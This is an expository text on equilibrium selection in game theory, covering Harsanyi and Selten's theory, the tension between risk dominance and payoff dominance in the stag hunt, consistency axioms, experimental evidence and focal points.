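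| What A and B name | Original payoffs, A's first | Rewritten payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both name 70–30 | 70, 30 | 3, 3 |
| Both name 50–50 | 50, 50 | 1, 5 |
| Different splits | 40, 0 | 0, 0 |

If the splits are now renamed "left" and "right", an agent that looks for equal numbers would go from naming 50–50 to naming "left", which is the old 70–30. Harsanyi and Selten's theory selects 70–30 in both versions, because the products of the deviation losses shrink from 900 and 500 to 9 and 5 but keep the same order.

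Harsanyi and Selten's theory ignores the players' names and roles, the names and order of their strategies, and the unit and zero point of each player's utility. It takes account of what happens if the players fail to agree, which agreements are available and who knows what, because these are part of the game's structure. It also takes account of some differences that leave the players' best replies unchanged, because it compares the players' payoffs in different equilibria.

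Timing is a harder case. If player 1 moves first but player 2 has to choose without seeing the move, the players have the same options, information and payoffs as if they had moved together, so a theory based on structure treats the two situations alike. *The canonical extensive form of a game form Part II. Representation* suggests that people may not, using the example of a symmetric game that can be drawn as two different trees. One equilibrium seems more likely when everybody knows that player 1 moves first, and the paper cites experiments by Rapoport in support. The other tree may favour a different equilibrium.

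### What symmetry costs

Suppose two players each name one of two outcomes. Outcome X gives player 1 a payoff of 3 and player 2 a payoff of 1, and outcome Y reverses these payoffs. If they name different outcomes, both get nothing.

If we swap the players and also swap the names X and Y, we get the same game. A theory that recommended X would have to recommend Y after the swap. But it may make only one recommendation for the same game, so it can recommend neither X nor Y.

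One other equilibrium remains, in which each player names its own favourite with a probability of 3/4. If player 1 does this, player 2 expects 3/4 × 1 = 0.75 from naming X and 1/4 × 3 = 0.75 from naming Y, so it has no reason to change. The same is true of player 1. The probability that they name the same outcome is

3/4 × 1/4 + 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/8

The players match three times out of eight and otherwise both get nothing. A match gives each player 2 on average, so each expects 0.75, which is less than the 1 it would get from its less favoured outcome.

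The players would do better by each tossing a fair coin, since they would match half the time and expect 1 each. But if player 2 tosses a coin, player 1 expects 1.5 from naming its favourite outcome and only 0.5 from naming the other, so it would name its favourite instead of tossing. No advice that treats the players alike and has them choose independently can give them more than 1 each.

Two people in this position might let the older one choose, or take whichever outcome appears first on the page, and each would then be sure of at least 1. Harsanyi and Selten's postulates exclude these solutions because age and page order are not part of the game. Giving up that sure payoff allows the theory to apply universally. A theory that relied on page order could not select an outcome for two players who saw the outcomes in different orders.

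### Solving a game in pieces

Harsanyi and Selten also required a game's solution to be consistent with the solutions of its subgames, which are later parts of the game that are games in themselves. Subgame consistency requires a subgame to have the same solution whatever moves led to it. Truncation consistency requires that replacing a subgame with the payoffs from its solution leaves the solution of the rest of the game unchanged.

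Cell consistency applies a similar idea to groups of players. A cell is a group whose payoffs outsiders can affect only by multiplying them by a positive number or adding a constant. If a government office decides whether to top up every payment to A and B by 10 per cent, A and B still form a cell. The theory must solve their negotiation as if the office did not exist.

Suppose player 1 can take 2 units for certain, leaving player 2 with nothing, or turn them down and play the game with outcomes X and Y. Harsanyi and Selten's theory solves the later game first. That game is worth 0.75 to player 1, so player 1 should take the 2 units. If player 1 turns them down anyway, player 2 has to treat this as a mistake and mix between X and Y as before.

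Many game theorists find this odd. Player 1 would not give up 2 units to name Y, which gives it at most 1, so it must be planning to name X and get 3. Player 2 should then name X too, and player 1, foreseeing this, should turn down the 2. Subgame consistency rules out this kind of reasoning, called forward induction, in which players infer the purpose of earlier moves.

The same requirement makes A's share depend on when A gives up its 40 units. The Harsanyi–Selten solution gives A about 63 when A either takes the 40 or names a split in a single move. Suppose instead that A must first turn down the 40 where B can see it, and then both name a split. This leaves a unanimity game over 100 units in which neither side has a fallback, and its solution is 50–50 whatever A gave up. A prefers 50 to 40, so it turns down the 40 and gets 50. If A models the game as one step and B models it as two, A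 names 63–37, B names 50–50, and they get nothing.

### The procedure in order

The full procedure begins by writing the game in what Harsanyi and Selten called the standard form. This form divides each player into agents, one for every point where the player may have to choose, and gives each agent that player's payoffs. Using separate agents ensures that each choice is sensible when it is made. The form also records which agents belong to the same player, because those agents should have the same expectations about the other players.

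Next, the procedure assumes that every agent chooses each of its actions by accident with the same tiny probability, so play has some chance of reaching every point in the game. The procedure solves this altered game and takes the limit of its solutions as the probability shrinks to zero. According to van Damme, the 1988 book does not address whether the limit always exists, but refers to an unpublished paper suggesting that it should.

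The procedure then splits the altered game into its smallest cells and solves each one separately. It first reduces each cell by deleting inferior actions. An action is inferior if another action of the same agent is a best reply to all the same beliefs and to some others as well. The procedure also replaces two actions of an agent with an equal mixture of them if no player cares which one the agent takes, or if the agent's own player never cares. If a reduction splits the game into new cells, the procedure returns to the decomposition step.

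The game that remains may still have several equilibria. The theory looks for the smallest sets of strategies that contain all the best replies to any belief confined to the set. An equilibrium in which each player has only one best reply forms such a set by itself. In each set, the tracing procedure finds one equilibrium, starting from the belief that all the strategies are equally likely. During tracing, each player's payoff is a weighted average of what it would get if the others acted as the starting belief predicts and what it would get if they followed their current plans. The weight on current plans rises gradually from 0 to 1, and the players adjust their plans as it rises.

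For example, suppose A and B can each name 60–40 or 40–60 and get nothing if they name different splits. If each thinks the other is equally likely to name either one, A plans to name 60–40, which is worth 30 on average, rather than 40–60, which is worth 20. B plans to name 40–60. Let t be the weight each puts on the other's current plan, with the rest on the initial belief. A's plan is worth 30(1 − t), because it clashes with B's, and switching is worth 40t + 20(1 − t). These are equal when t is 1/5, and B is also indifferent at that point. They would agree if only one of them switched, but nothing determines which one.

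Harsanyi and Selten therefore used a second version of the tracing procedure, which adds a small logarithmic penalty that keeps every strategy in use. This version treats A and B alike and leads to the mixed equilibrium, in which each names its favourite split 60 per cent of the time. The two agents match 48 per cent of the time, and each expects 24 units.

The last step compares the equilibria the procedure has found. It applies payoff dominance first, then risk dominance if neither equilibrium is better for everybody. Outside the simplest games, risk dominance uses the tracing procedure, with a starting belief that treats all levels of confidence as equally likely. In the game with 70–30 and 50–50, A prefers to name 70–30 if B names it with a probability above 1/4, and B prefers to name it if A does so with a probability above 5/8. The starting belief is therefore that A names 70–30 with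 a probability of 3/4 and B with a probability of 3/8. Both probabilities are high enough for the other side to name 70–30, so both plan to name it from the start and never need to adjust. If several equilibria tie, the procedure replaces them with the result of tracing from an equal mixture of them, then compares again.

Researchers still use this theory to generate predictions. *General Social Agents* (2025) applies a slightly modified version to games played by people and AI systems. Many of these games have more than one symmetric equilibrium. The paper justifies symmetry on the grounds that the participants play independently. The procedure gave a single prediction for each of 1,487 games, and 41 per cent of the equilibria it selected were mixed.

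### Listing an agreement twice

An agent that treats every item on a menu as equally likely is sensitive to how somebody wrote the menu. With 60–40 and 40–60 each listed once, A and B make incompatible choices. Suppose the menu now lists 60–40 twice, once as "A gets 60" and once as "B gets 40", and naming either entry counts as naming the same agreement. The chance that the other side names 60–40 now appears to be 2/3:

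| | Expected from naming 60–40 | Expected from naming 40–60 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 × 2/3 = 40 | 40 × 1/3 = 13.3 |
| B | 40 × 2/3 = 26.7 | 60 × 1/3 = 20 |

Both agents name 60–40, so whoever writes the menu can choose the split. B would do better with a menu that lists 40–60 twice. If each agent writes its own menu and repeats its own favourite split, they disagree again.

Harsanyi and Selten's procedure merges exact duplicates, so its starting beliefs don't count 60–40 twice. But it adds the mistakes before it merges anything. Suppose each agent names each entry by accident 1 per cent of the time. Each agent then chooses 60–40 by accident 2 per cent of the time and 40–60 only 1 per cent of the time, so the game is no longer quite symmetric after the merger. By unilaterally abandoning 60–40, A would lose about 57.2 and B about 37.8, and the product of these losses is 2,165. For 40–60, the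 losses are about 36.9 and 56.3, and their product is 2,074.

So 60–40 is risk-dominant. Making the mistakes rarer narrows the gap between the products but never closes it, and the limit is also 60–40. Repeating one line on the menu moves the solution from a mixture worth 24 to each side to a certain deal that gives A 60 and B 40. This happens only because the original game was perfectly balanced. In the game with 70–30 and 50–50, the products are too far apart for rare mistakes to reverse their order.

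Van Damme gives an example in which listing a strategy twice changes the theory's advice without affecting the outcome. Player 1 can take 2 units or play a game in which both players name left or right. Player 1 gets 1 if the names match, and player 2 gets 1 if they don't. Player 1 always takes the 2 units, but the theory must also specify what player 2 should do if player 1 declines them by mistake. It recommends left and right with equal probability. If we list two copies of player 1's plan to decline and name left, that mistake becomes twice as likely as declining and naming right, and the theory recommends that player 2 name right. If we instead list two copies of the plan to decline and name right, it recommends left. Such mistakes can also lead the theory to recommend a dominated strategy, one that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse.

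Duplicates also cause problems for other theories based on mistakes. *A general definition of perfect equilibrium* (Flesch, Kops and colleagues, 2025) takes Selten's earlier idea of robustness to small mistakes and extends it to games with infinitely many actions, such as a demand game in which a player can ask for any fraction of a unit. Its solution meets a weak form of the requirement that duplicates not matter, but only if it allows a broader kind of randomisation than ordinary probability distributions.

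### Kohlberg and Mertens's stricter requirement

In 1986, the game theorists Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens proposed that a solution should stay the same under a wider range of changes in presentation. They required games with the same reduced normal form to have the same solutions. A game's normal form lists each player's complete plans and the payoffs from every combination of them. The reduced normal form leaves out any plan that gives everyone the same payoffs as a mixture of other plans. They argued that a player can always toss a coin to choose between two plans, so listing the coin toss as a separate plan gives the player nothing new.

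Harsanyi and Selten's theory doesn't meet this requirement. In the earlier example, A can either take 40 units or name a split. The theory selects 63–37 if A chooses in one step and 50–50 if it chooses in two, even though both versions have the same normal form.

Adding a lottery can change the outcome of the game in which player 1 can take 2 units or go on to X and Y. We can add a lottery in which player 1 takes the 2 units with probability 3/4 and otherwise names X. We can draw the new game so that player 1 first either takes the 2 units or goes on to a stage with three options, which are to name X, name Y or use the lottery. The lottery gives player 1 an average of 2.25 if player 2 names X and 1.5 if player 2 names Y. Naming Y gives player 1 only 0 and 1 in those cases, so player 1 would never do it. Player 2 therefore names X, and player 1 goes on to the later stage and gets 3.

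Harsanyi and Selten's theory must select this result, because it is the only one in which every later choice is sensible. But for the original drawing of the game, the theory selected the result in which player 1 takes the 2 units. The two drawings differ only in whether they list a lottery that player 1 could use in both.

Kohlberg and Mertens's requirement also has a drawback. It selects X if player 1 has the outside option and Y if player 2 has it. The players end up in the same later game in both cases, so a theory of that game must allow both X and Y, with the choice between them depending on the context. Van Damme concludes that the two approaches are incompatible but that each is coherent.

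Kohlberg and Mertens therefore gave up unique recommendations and used sets of equilibria as solutions. Van Damme (1991), in *Refinements of Nash Equilibrium*, reports that they considered it unduly restrictive to require a theory to specify one choice in every contingency. In the left–right example, both of player 1's plans to decline are worse than taking the 2 units. Player 2's best choice is left if we delete the plan to name left, and right if we delete the plan to name right. The game gives no reason to delete one plan before the other, so Kohlberg and Mertens would make no definite recommendation to player 2.

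Govindan and Wilson (2025), in *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection in Generic Extensive-Form Games*, develop this approach by requiring that adding irrelevant strategies or players leave the solutions unchanged. They describe this as ruling out framing effects, in which people respond differently to the same information when it is presented differently. They also require solutions to include an equilibrium that remains sensible at every later point in the game. In almost all games, these conditions allow only stable outcomes, roughly those that survive every pattern of small mistakes and not only uniform ones. Govindan and Wilson admit that checking for stability is "a forbidding task". Stability would not settle the X–Y game either, because X, Y and the mixed equilibrium are all stable.

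### Why consistency rules out selection

A different kind of consistency is a problem for any theory that selects among equilibria. Suppose a theory recommends a strategy to each player in a game, and some of the players commit to following it. The others now face a smaller game, and consistency requires that the theory's advice to them still be a solution of that game. One-person rationality requires that when only one player is left to choose, the theory accept any strategy that gives that player the highest payoff. A theory that meets both conditions can recommend only Nash equilibria.

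In *Equilibrium Selection and Consistency*, Norde, Potters and colleagues (1996) proved that a theory that meets both conditions and offers a solution for every game must accept all the Nash equilibria. Their result covers all finite games with mixed strategies and a class of games with infinitely many strategies.

An example shows why. A and B can again name 60–40 or 40–60, but a third player, C, now chooses whether to change their game. If C changes it, A and B each get 100 for naming 60–40 and nothing for naming 40–60, whatever the other does, and C gets 9. If C leaves the game alone, C gets 10 when A and B both name 60–40 and nothing otherwise.

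This larger game has only one equilibrium. If the chance that both name 60–40 were below 90 per cent, C would change the game and both would then name 60–40 for certain, contradicting the assumption. If the chance is 90 per cent or more, A and B are each confident enough in the other to name 60–40 for certain, and C leaves the game alone.

A theory that offers a solution for every game must accept this equilibrium. Once C has committed to leaving the game alone, A and B face their original game, so consistency makes 60–40 a solution of the original as well. If we replace C with a player who favours 40–60 in the same way, consistency makes 40–60 a solution too, so the theory can't single out either division.

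Harsanyi and Selten avoid this result because their cell consistency requirement is weaker. C can change which split A and B want to name, so A and B don't form a cell. The theory may therefore recommend 60–40 in the larger game and the mixed equilibrium in the original. The argument of Norde and colleagues also relies on adding players, so it doesn't apply to a theory meant only for games with a fixed number of players.

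In *A choice-based axiomatization of Nash equilibrium*, Crescenzi (2025) reaches a similar conclusion without adding players. If B can name only 40–60 while A can name either split, A's best choice is 40–60. Likewise, if A can name only 40–60, B's best choice is 40–60. In both restricted games, each player's choice is best whatever the other does, so Crescenzi's axiom of joint dominance requires a theory to accept 40–60. Another axiom, merging consistency, requires that an outcome that solves two games also solve the game that combines their strategies. So 40–60 is a solution of the full game, and the same argument applies to every other Nash equilibrium. Any theory that accepts only some of them violates one of the two axioms.

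Joint dominance is hard to reject, but merging consistency is open to doubt. A would accept 40–60 if B could name nothing else, though that is weak evidence of what A should name when B is free to choose 60–40.

*A Robust Characterization of Nash Equilibrium* (Brandl and Brandt, 2023) keeps the number of players fixed and uses three axioms. If a player has an action that is better than all their others whatever anyone else does, they must play it with positive probability. If the same strategies are a solution of two games, they must also be a solution when a coin toss, made after the players have chosen, decides which of the games they are playing. Copying an action must make no difference, except that a player may divide the action's probability between the copies in any way. The only theory that always offers a solution and satisfies all three axioms is the one that accepts every Nash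 equilibrium. A theory that selects among equilibria must therefore break at least one axiom, and Harsanyi and Selten's breaks the one about copies.

Dufwenberg, Norde and Reijnierse, in *The consistency principle for set-valued solutions and a new direction*, respond with theories that assign each game, as its solution, a collection of sets of strategies from which players may choose. These theories can have desirable properties that theories based on single combinations of strategies lack. But if A and B are both told that they may name either 60–40 or 40–60, they still have to decide which to name.

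## Why do best-reply invariance and payoff dominance conflict?

Besides names, order and units, a theory might ignore payoff changes that give no player a reason to act differently. Suppose somebody promises A 10 extra units if B names 50–50, whatever A names. The promise adds the same amount to each of A's options, so A's best choice stays the same for any belief about B. Best-reply invariance requires a theory to give the same solution to any two games that have the same best replies to every belief.

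Best-reply invariance suits a theory of individual choice, in which players compare only their own options, and Harsanyi and Selten used it to define risk dominance. But they also thought that rational players should choose an equilibrium that is better for everybody (payoff dominance), and no theory can satisfy both requirements.

### Four axioms for risk dominance

Harsanyi and Selten derived risk dominance from four axioms. The axioms cover games with two players, two strategies each, and two equilibria that any lone deviator would regret leaving. Van Damme lists them:

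- Either one of the equilibria dominates the other, or neither does.
- If the game treats the players alike and they prefer different equilibria, neither dominates.
- Games with the same best replies have the same dominance relation.
- If an equilibrium dominates or ties, and we raise one player's payoff in it while leaving all other payoffs alone, it dominates.

The unanimity game with 70–30 and 50–50 shows why these axioms are enough. A does best to name 70–30 if the probability that B names it is at least 1/4, and B does best to name it if the probability that A does is at least 5/8. By the third axiom, only these two thresholds matter, so we can study any other game that has the same ones.

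In one game, the players get nothing if they name different splits. If both name 70–30, A gets 5 and B gets 3, and if both name 50–50, A gets 3 and B gets 5. The game treats the players alike and they want different equilibria, so neither equilibrium dominates. The thresholds for 70–30 are 3/8 for A and 5/8 for B, which add up to 1. If A's payoff from 70–30 rises to 9, A's threshold falls to 1/4, and 70–30 dominates by the fourth axiom. The thresholds are then 1/4 and 5/8, the same as in the original game, so by best-reply invariance 70–30 dominates there too.

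The same steps work for every game of this kind. An equilibrium ties with its rival if its thresholds add up to 1 and dominates if they add up to less. The equilibrium with the smaller sum always has the larger product of deviation losses, so the axioms allow only the rule that Harsanyi and Selten used.

### A stag hunt and its twin

The stag hunt takes its name from a story by Rousseau, in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together, while each can catch a hare alone. Van Damme uses these payoffs:

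| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hare | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both players hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both players hunting hare. If the other player hunts stag with probability q, hunting stag is worth 4q on average and hunting hare is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), so stag is better when q is above 2/3.

Now subtract 3 from a player's payoff whenever the other player hunts stag:

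| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Hare | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Game theorists call this a Hi-Lo game, because the players only want to match and one match is better for both. Hunting stag is worth q and hunting hare is worth 2(1 − q), so stag is again better when q is above 2/3. Each player loses 3q on average whatever it does, so the loss cancels out when comparing the two.

Payoff dominance selects stag in the stag hunt, where it pays 4 instead of 2, and hare in the Hi-Lo game, where it pays 2 instead of 1. Best-reply invariance requires the same choice in both games, so no theory can satisfy both conditions. Risk dominance selects hare in both, because the product of the deviation losses is 1 × 1 = 1 for stag and 2 × 2 = 4 for hare. Harsanyi and Selten's full theory puts payoff dominance first, so it switches from stag to hare. This doesn't break their rule about isomorphic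 games, because the Hi-Lo game subtracts 3 from a player's stag hunt payoff only when the other player hunts stag, which is not a positive linear transformation of that player's payoffs.

*Axiomatic Approach to Solutions of Games* (Babichenko, 2014) extends the conflict beyond this pair of games to a general result for any number of players, using an invariance condition that covers only bonuses a player cannot influence. Suppose a game has payoffs between −1 and 1 and two strict equilibria, meaning that any player who deviates alone earns less. Suppose also that each player gets a bonus of 3 whenever all the others play their parts in one chosen equilibrium. Everyone now gets at least 2 in that equilibrium. A player who deviates alone keeps the bonus but earns less from the original game, and a player without the bonus gets at most 1. The chosen equilibrium is therefore the best outcome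 for everyone, and a theory that respects payoff dominance must select it alone. If the bonuses were attached to the other equilibrium, the theory would have to select that one instead. Neither set of bonuses changes the best replies, so invariance would require the original game to have two different unique solutions.

The conflict remains even if a theory may recommend several solutions. Babichenko showed that such a theory must accept every equilibrium in which nobody randomises if these bonuses do not change its recommendations and it always includes an outcome that is best for everyone when one exists. Norde and colleagues reached a similar result by adding players to a game, whereas Babichenko kept the same players and changed their payoffs.

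### The case for payoff dominance

Harsanyi and Selten reasoned that both hunters would choose stag if they trusted each other, and that both would like that trust to exist. They thought risk matters only when players are uncertain about each other, and that rational players have no reason to be uncertain if one equilibrium is best for everyone. A related argument draws on Schelling's idea of tacit bargaining. The players know they would persuade each other to hunt stag if they could talk, so they can reach the same conclusion without talking.

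Stag is a good choice only for a player who expects the other to choose it, and the other player is in the same position. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, object that arguments like Schelling's almost amount to assuming collective rationality, and note that Harsanyi and Selten knew their justification was questionable. They also ask whether the better equilibrium is always the more appealing one. Suppose you are offered a bet that wins you $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and loses you $90,000 if the stranger declines. Accepting is profitable on average only if the stranger is more than 90 per cent likely to accept. Van Damme and Carlsson think many people would hesitate even if they could talk to the stranger first.

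Another defence treats the group, rather than each player, as the decision maker. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, describe players who ask "What do we want?" and then do their part in the best joint plan. Such players hunt stag if it is common knowledge that both reason this way. Caring about the other player would not have this effect. In the Hi-Lo game, both players always earn the same amount, so replacing each player's payoff with a weighted average of the two leaves the table unchanged, and both equilibria remain.

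A team reasoner has no reason to accept best-reply invariance, because its choice does not start from one player's best reply. But Gold and Colman acknowledge that the theory of team reasoning is not well developed for games without a single best outcome for the group, such as dividing money. Player 1 and player 2 can each ask what "we" want from 100 units and still not know whether the split should be 60–40 or 40–60.

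### Why talk may not create trust

Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that talking beforehand cannot give the players the trust they lack. In his version of the stag hunt, two stag hunters get 9 each and two hare hunters get 7 each. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 8 and the stag hunter gets nothing. A player who promises to hunt stag and means it wants the other to hunt stag too, because that pays 9 instead of 0. But so does a player who makes the promise while secretly planning to hunt hare, because that pays 8 instead of 7. Both kinds of player would make the same promise, so hearing it doesn't help the other player predict what they will do.

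Harsanyi and Selten discussed this argument in the postscript to their book and concluded that players in general cannot be expected to follow payoff dominance "unless, from the very beginning, payoff dominance is part of the rationality concept". Talking about payoff dominance does not make it part of the players' rationality concept.

The argument does not carry over to the Hi-Lo game. A player who plans to hunt hare there gets 2 if the other does the same and nothing otherwise, so it has no reason to lie about its plan. The stag hunt has the same best replies, but players there cannot believe each other. The 3 units were irrelevant when a player could not affect whether the other hunted stag, but a player who can talk might affect it. A defender of best-reply invariance can accept this, because once the model includes the messages as moves, the two games no longer have the same best replies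 and the requirement does not apply to them.

People trust such promises more than Aumann's logic suggests they should. *Pre-Play Communications and Credibility* reports an experiment in which one player could send the other a message before a game of this type. When senders chose their message before their action, announcing the risky action usually led to the efficient outcome. The announcement had much less effect when the receiver knew that the sender had already chosen an action. This fits part of Aumann's reasoning, since a sender who has already chosen the safe action has a motive only to mislead.

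According to Gold and Colman, Aumann's argument led Harsanyi to abandon the payoff-dominance principle. Harsanyi (1995), in *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information*, replaced it with a measure of how strong each player's incentive is to use each strategy. The theory uses these measures to estimate the probability that each equilibrium will emerge, and selects the most probable one. It compares all the equilibria at once, so it avoids the cycles that can arise when risk dominance compares them in pairs. An agent built on the 1988 book hunts stag in van Damme's game, while an agent that looks for the least risky equilibrium hunts hare. If they meet, the stag hunter gets nothing and the hare hunter gets 3.

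### Doubt about the payoffs

Carlsson and van Damme justified risk dominance differently, without assuming any particular way of forming beliefs about an opponent. Suppose two stag hunters get 4 each and two hare hunters get x each. If one player hunts stag and the other hare, the stag hunter gets 0 and the hare hunter gets x + 1. The game above is the case x = 2. The players know that x lies between −1 and 4, with all values equally likely, but each observes it with a small error.

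A player who sees a value well below 0 hunts stag, because stag is then better whatever the other does. A player who sees a value well above 3 hunts hare for the same reason. Somebody who sees a value slightly above 0 must allow for an opponent who saw one below 0 and will certainly hunt stag, which makes stag the better choice there too. The reasoning spreads inwards from both ends until it meets at a single cutoff. A player at the cutoff thinks it equally likely that the other saw a lower value and will hunt stag, or a higher one and will hunt hare. It is indifferent when

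4 × 1/2 = x + 1/2, so x = 3/2.

With x = 2, both players hunt hare, even though both are almost sure that hunting stag together would double their payoffs. The risk-dominance cutoff is the same for every x.

The two approaches no longer always agree when there are three players. Suppose three parties can form a venture that pays each of them 50 if all join, or each can sign a standard contract that pays every party the same fixed amount, whatever the others do. A party that joins the venture gets nothing unless both others join. Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance selects the venture if the contract pays less than about 19, while the approach based on doubt about payoffs selects it only if the contract pays less than about 16.7. Werner Güth's rule, which compares products of deviation losses, selects it if the contract pays less than 25, for any number of parties. With a contract worth 18,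 agents using these methods would disagree about whether to join, although all three methods compare risks and none uses payoff dominance.

### What this means for bargaining

Payoff dominance never ranks two efficient splits, because if one were better for both sides, the other would be inefficient. Risk dominance therefore decides between them. It favoured 70–30 over 50–50 in both the unanimity game and the demand game, and a short calculation shows why it always ranks efficient splits the same way in the two games.

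Let one split pay A and B the amounts a and b, and let another pay a′ and b′, where A prefers the former and B the latter. The fallbacks are s and t. In the demand game the products of deviation losses are

(a − a′)(b − t) and (a′ − s)(b′ − b).

Adding (a′ − s)(b − t) to both (a − a′)(b − t) and (a′ − s)(b′ − b) gives (a − s)(b − t) and (a′ − s)(b′ − t). These are the Nash products, and they are also the products of deviation losses in the unanimity game. Adding the same number to both cannot change which is larger.

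Payments that don't depend on the recipient's own choice can still make one agreement payoff dominant. Suppose A and B can name 60–40 or 40–60 in the unanimity game, with no fallbacks, and each receives a subsidy of 100 whenever the other names 60–40. Agreement on 60–40 now pays 160 and 140, while agreement on 40–60 pays 40 and 60, so payoff dominance selects 60–40. Neither player's best replies have changed. If A includes the subsidies in its model and B omits them as irrelevant, A confidently names 60–40, while B, using Harsanyi and Selten's procedure, still randomises.

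Nor does an inefficient agreement cause a conflict by itself. If A and B can name either 50–50 or a wasteful 40–40, with no fallbacks, the products are 2,500 and 1,600, and both criteria select 50–50. In a unanimity game an agreement that is better for both sides always has the larger product. The conflict appears when the inefficient agreement is also safe, in the sense that it pays a side that chooses it even if the other side does not. Suppose A and B can commit to a joint venture worth 50 each, or sign a standard contract worth 30 to whoever signs it:

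| | B joins the venture | B signs the contract |
|---|---|---|
| A joins the venture | 50, 50 | 0, 30 |
| A signs the contract | 30, 0 | 30, 30 |

Payoff dominance selects the venture, but risk dominance selects the contract, because the product of the two sides' losses from deviating alone is 900 (30 × 30) at the contract and only 400 (20 × 20) at the venture. Joining is the better choice only if the other side is more than 60 per cent likely to join. If A follows payoff dominance and B follows risk dominance, A gets nothing and B gets 30, out of a possible joint total of 100. Both criteria would select the venture if the contract paid less than 25.

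When a third player is involved, the players may fail to reach an outcome that all of them prefer to the one they get. In an example of van Damme's, player 3 can take a deal that pays all three players 1, or leave the decision to players 1 and 2, who can then agree on either 2 for everybody or 3 for each of themselves and nothing for player 3. All three prefer 2 each to 1 each. But once player 3 has handed over the decision, players 1 and 2 prefer to take 3 each, so player 3 has good reason to take the sure deal. Payoff dominance favors 2 each over the sure deal when applied to all three players, but it favors 3 each when applied only to players 1 and 2.

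### Experiments with the same best replies

If best-reply invariance described how people behave, they would play any two stag hunts with the same threshold in the same way. Battalio, Samuelson and van Huyck (2001), in *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games*, had groups play one of three games repeatedly. These are the payoffs to a player in each:

| Both stag | Stag alone | Hare alone | Both hare |
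|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0 | 35 | 40 |
| 45 | 0 | 40 | 20 |
| 45 | 0 | 42 | 12 |

In all three games, stag is the better choice only if the other player is more than 80 per cent likely to choose it. The games differ in how much a player loses by making the worse choice. If half of the others hunt stag, hunting stag earns a player 15 less on average than hunting hare in the top game, 7.5 less in the middle one and 4.5 less in the bottom one. Battalio and colleagues called this difference in expected payoff the optimisation premium. When the premium was larger, subjects responded more strongly to how others had played, and groups were more likely to end up hunting hare.

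The games also differ in how risky it is to hunt hare, which pays between 35 and 40 in the top game and between 12 and 42 in the bottom one. *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games* separates the effect of the premium from that of relative riskiness, which compares how widely the payoffs from each choice vary. Subjects hunted hare much more often when its payoff became steadier relative to that of stag and the premium stayed the same. Raising the premium while holding relative riskiness constant did not change how often they chose each action, but it made them more responsive to past play. Under either explanation, people respond to features of the payoffs that don't affect the best replies.

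Subjects don't simply follow payoff dominance either. Van Damme and Carlsson cite earlier experiments in which subjects often failed to coordinate on the better equilibrium. By contrast, in plain Hi-Lo games, where the two criteria agree, Gold and Colman report that virtually everyone chooses the better option.

### Recent work on strategic invariance

*Monotonicity and Bracketing in Games* (Sandomirskiy, Sung and colleagues, 2026) helps to show why payoff bonuses and the size of payoff differences should be treated separately. It studies theories in which players choose actions with higher expected payoffs more often and may treat two unrelated games separately. Apart from Nash equilibrium, these conditions lead to logit equilibrium, where the probability of an action is proportional to exp(λ × its expected payoff) and a larger λ means fewer mistakes. A bonus that depends only on the opponent's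 action multiplies the weight of every action by the same factor, so it doesn't change the choice probabilities, but doubling all the payoff differences does. Logit players would therefore behave differently in the three games of Battalio and colleagues, but they would play the stag hunt and its Hi-Lo twin in the same way.

Sandomirskiy and colleagues show that even invariance to bonuses rules out attitudes to risk and any effect of a player's wealth. Suppose the payoffs in the stag hunt are amounts of money and each player's utility is the square root of its money. A player should then hunt stag only if the other is more than 84 per cent likely to do so. In the Hi-Lo twin, the threshold is 59 per cent. Two agents with the same table of money payoffs can therefore disagree about whether a side payment matters if only one of them treats money as utility.

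These payments also affect maximin players, who choose the strategy whose lowest possible payoff is highest. In the stag hunt, a maximin player always hunts hare, which guarantees 2. In the Hi-Lo twin, neither action guarantees more than 0, so the player hunts stag two thirds of the time, which guarantees an average of 2/3. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (Hargreaves Heap and Seven, 2026) proves that, for any Nash equilibrium of a two-player game, bonuses of this kind can keep the best replies and the equilibrium's payoffs the same while making maximin play guarantee each player at least as much as the equilibrium pays. If both players have three or more actions and both randomise in the equilibrium, suitable bonuses can make maximin play strictly better for both.

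## When do labels decide a division, and when do payoffs override them?

In Harsanyi and Selten's theory, when neither side has a fallback, A and B randomise between 60–40 and 40–60, for an expected payoff of 24 each. If the menu lists 60–40 first and both sides take this as a hint, A gets 60 and B gets 40, so even B does better than by randomising.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling built a theory of bargaining around focal points, which are outcomes people converge on because each expects the other to notice the same thing. An outcome can stand out for reasons other than its payoffs. In one of his examples, two army commanders who can't talk must each decide where to stop advancing. If there is a river between them, each can expect the other to stop there. The river may leave one army with better land, but both armies still prefer that line to a battle.

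Schelling also asked people to match a partner's choice of "heads" or "tails". According to Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2025), in *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games*, 36 of the 42 chose heads. The chance that two of them, picked at random, made the same choice is

(36 × 35 + 6 × 5)/(42 × 41) = 0.75

The coordination index is the rate at which players' choices match. A theory that ignores labels gives players no reason to choose heads over tails, so they can do no better than toss a coin and match half the time. Only the label "heads" explains the increase to 75 per cent.

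### Choosing between descriptions

The economist Michael Bacharach proposed variable frame theory, which includes labels in the model. Players can choose only among the descriptions that come to mind, such as "a red block" or "any block".

Suppose two people win a prize if they choose the same one of ten blocks, two red and eight yellow. If both choose "a red block", they match half the time. With "a yellow block" they match one time in eight, and with "any block" one time in ten. Both do best with "a red block", so payoff dominance, Harsanyi and Selten's own criterion, selects it. The selection can therefore depend on colour, as long as the model lists the descriptions as strategies.

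Now suppose one of the yellow blocks has a knot in the wood that not everybody notices. If everyone who sees the knot chooses that block and everyone else chooses a red one, a player who sees it matches whenever the other player has seen it too. Choosing the knotted block is therefore better than both players choosing red only if the other player is more than 50 per cent likely to notice the knot.

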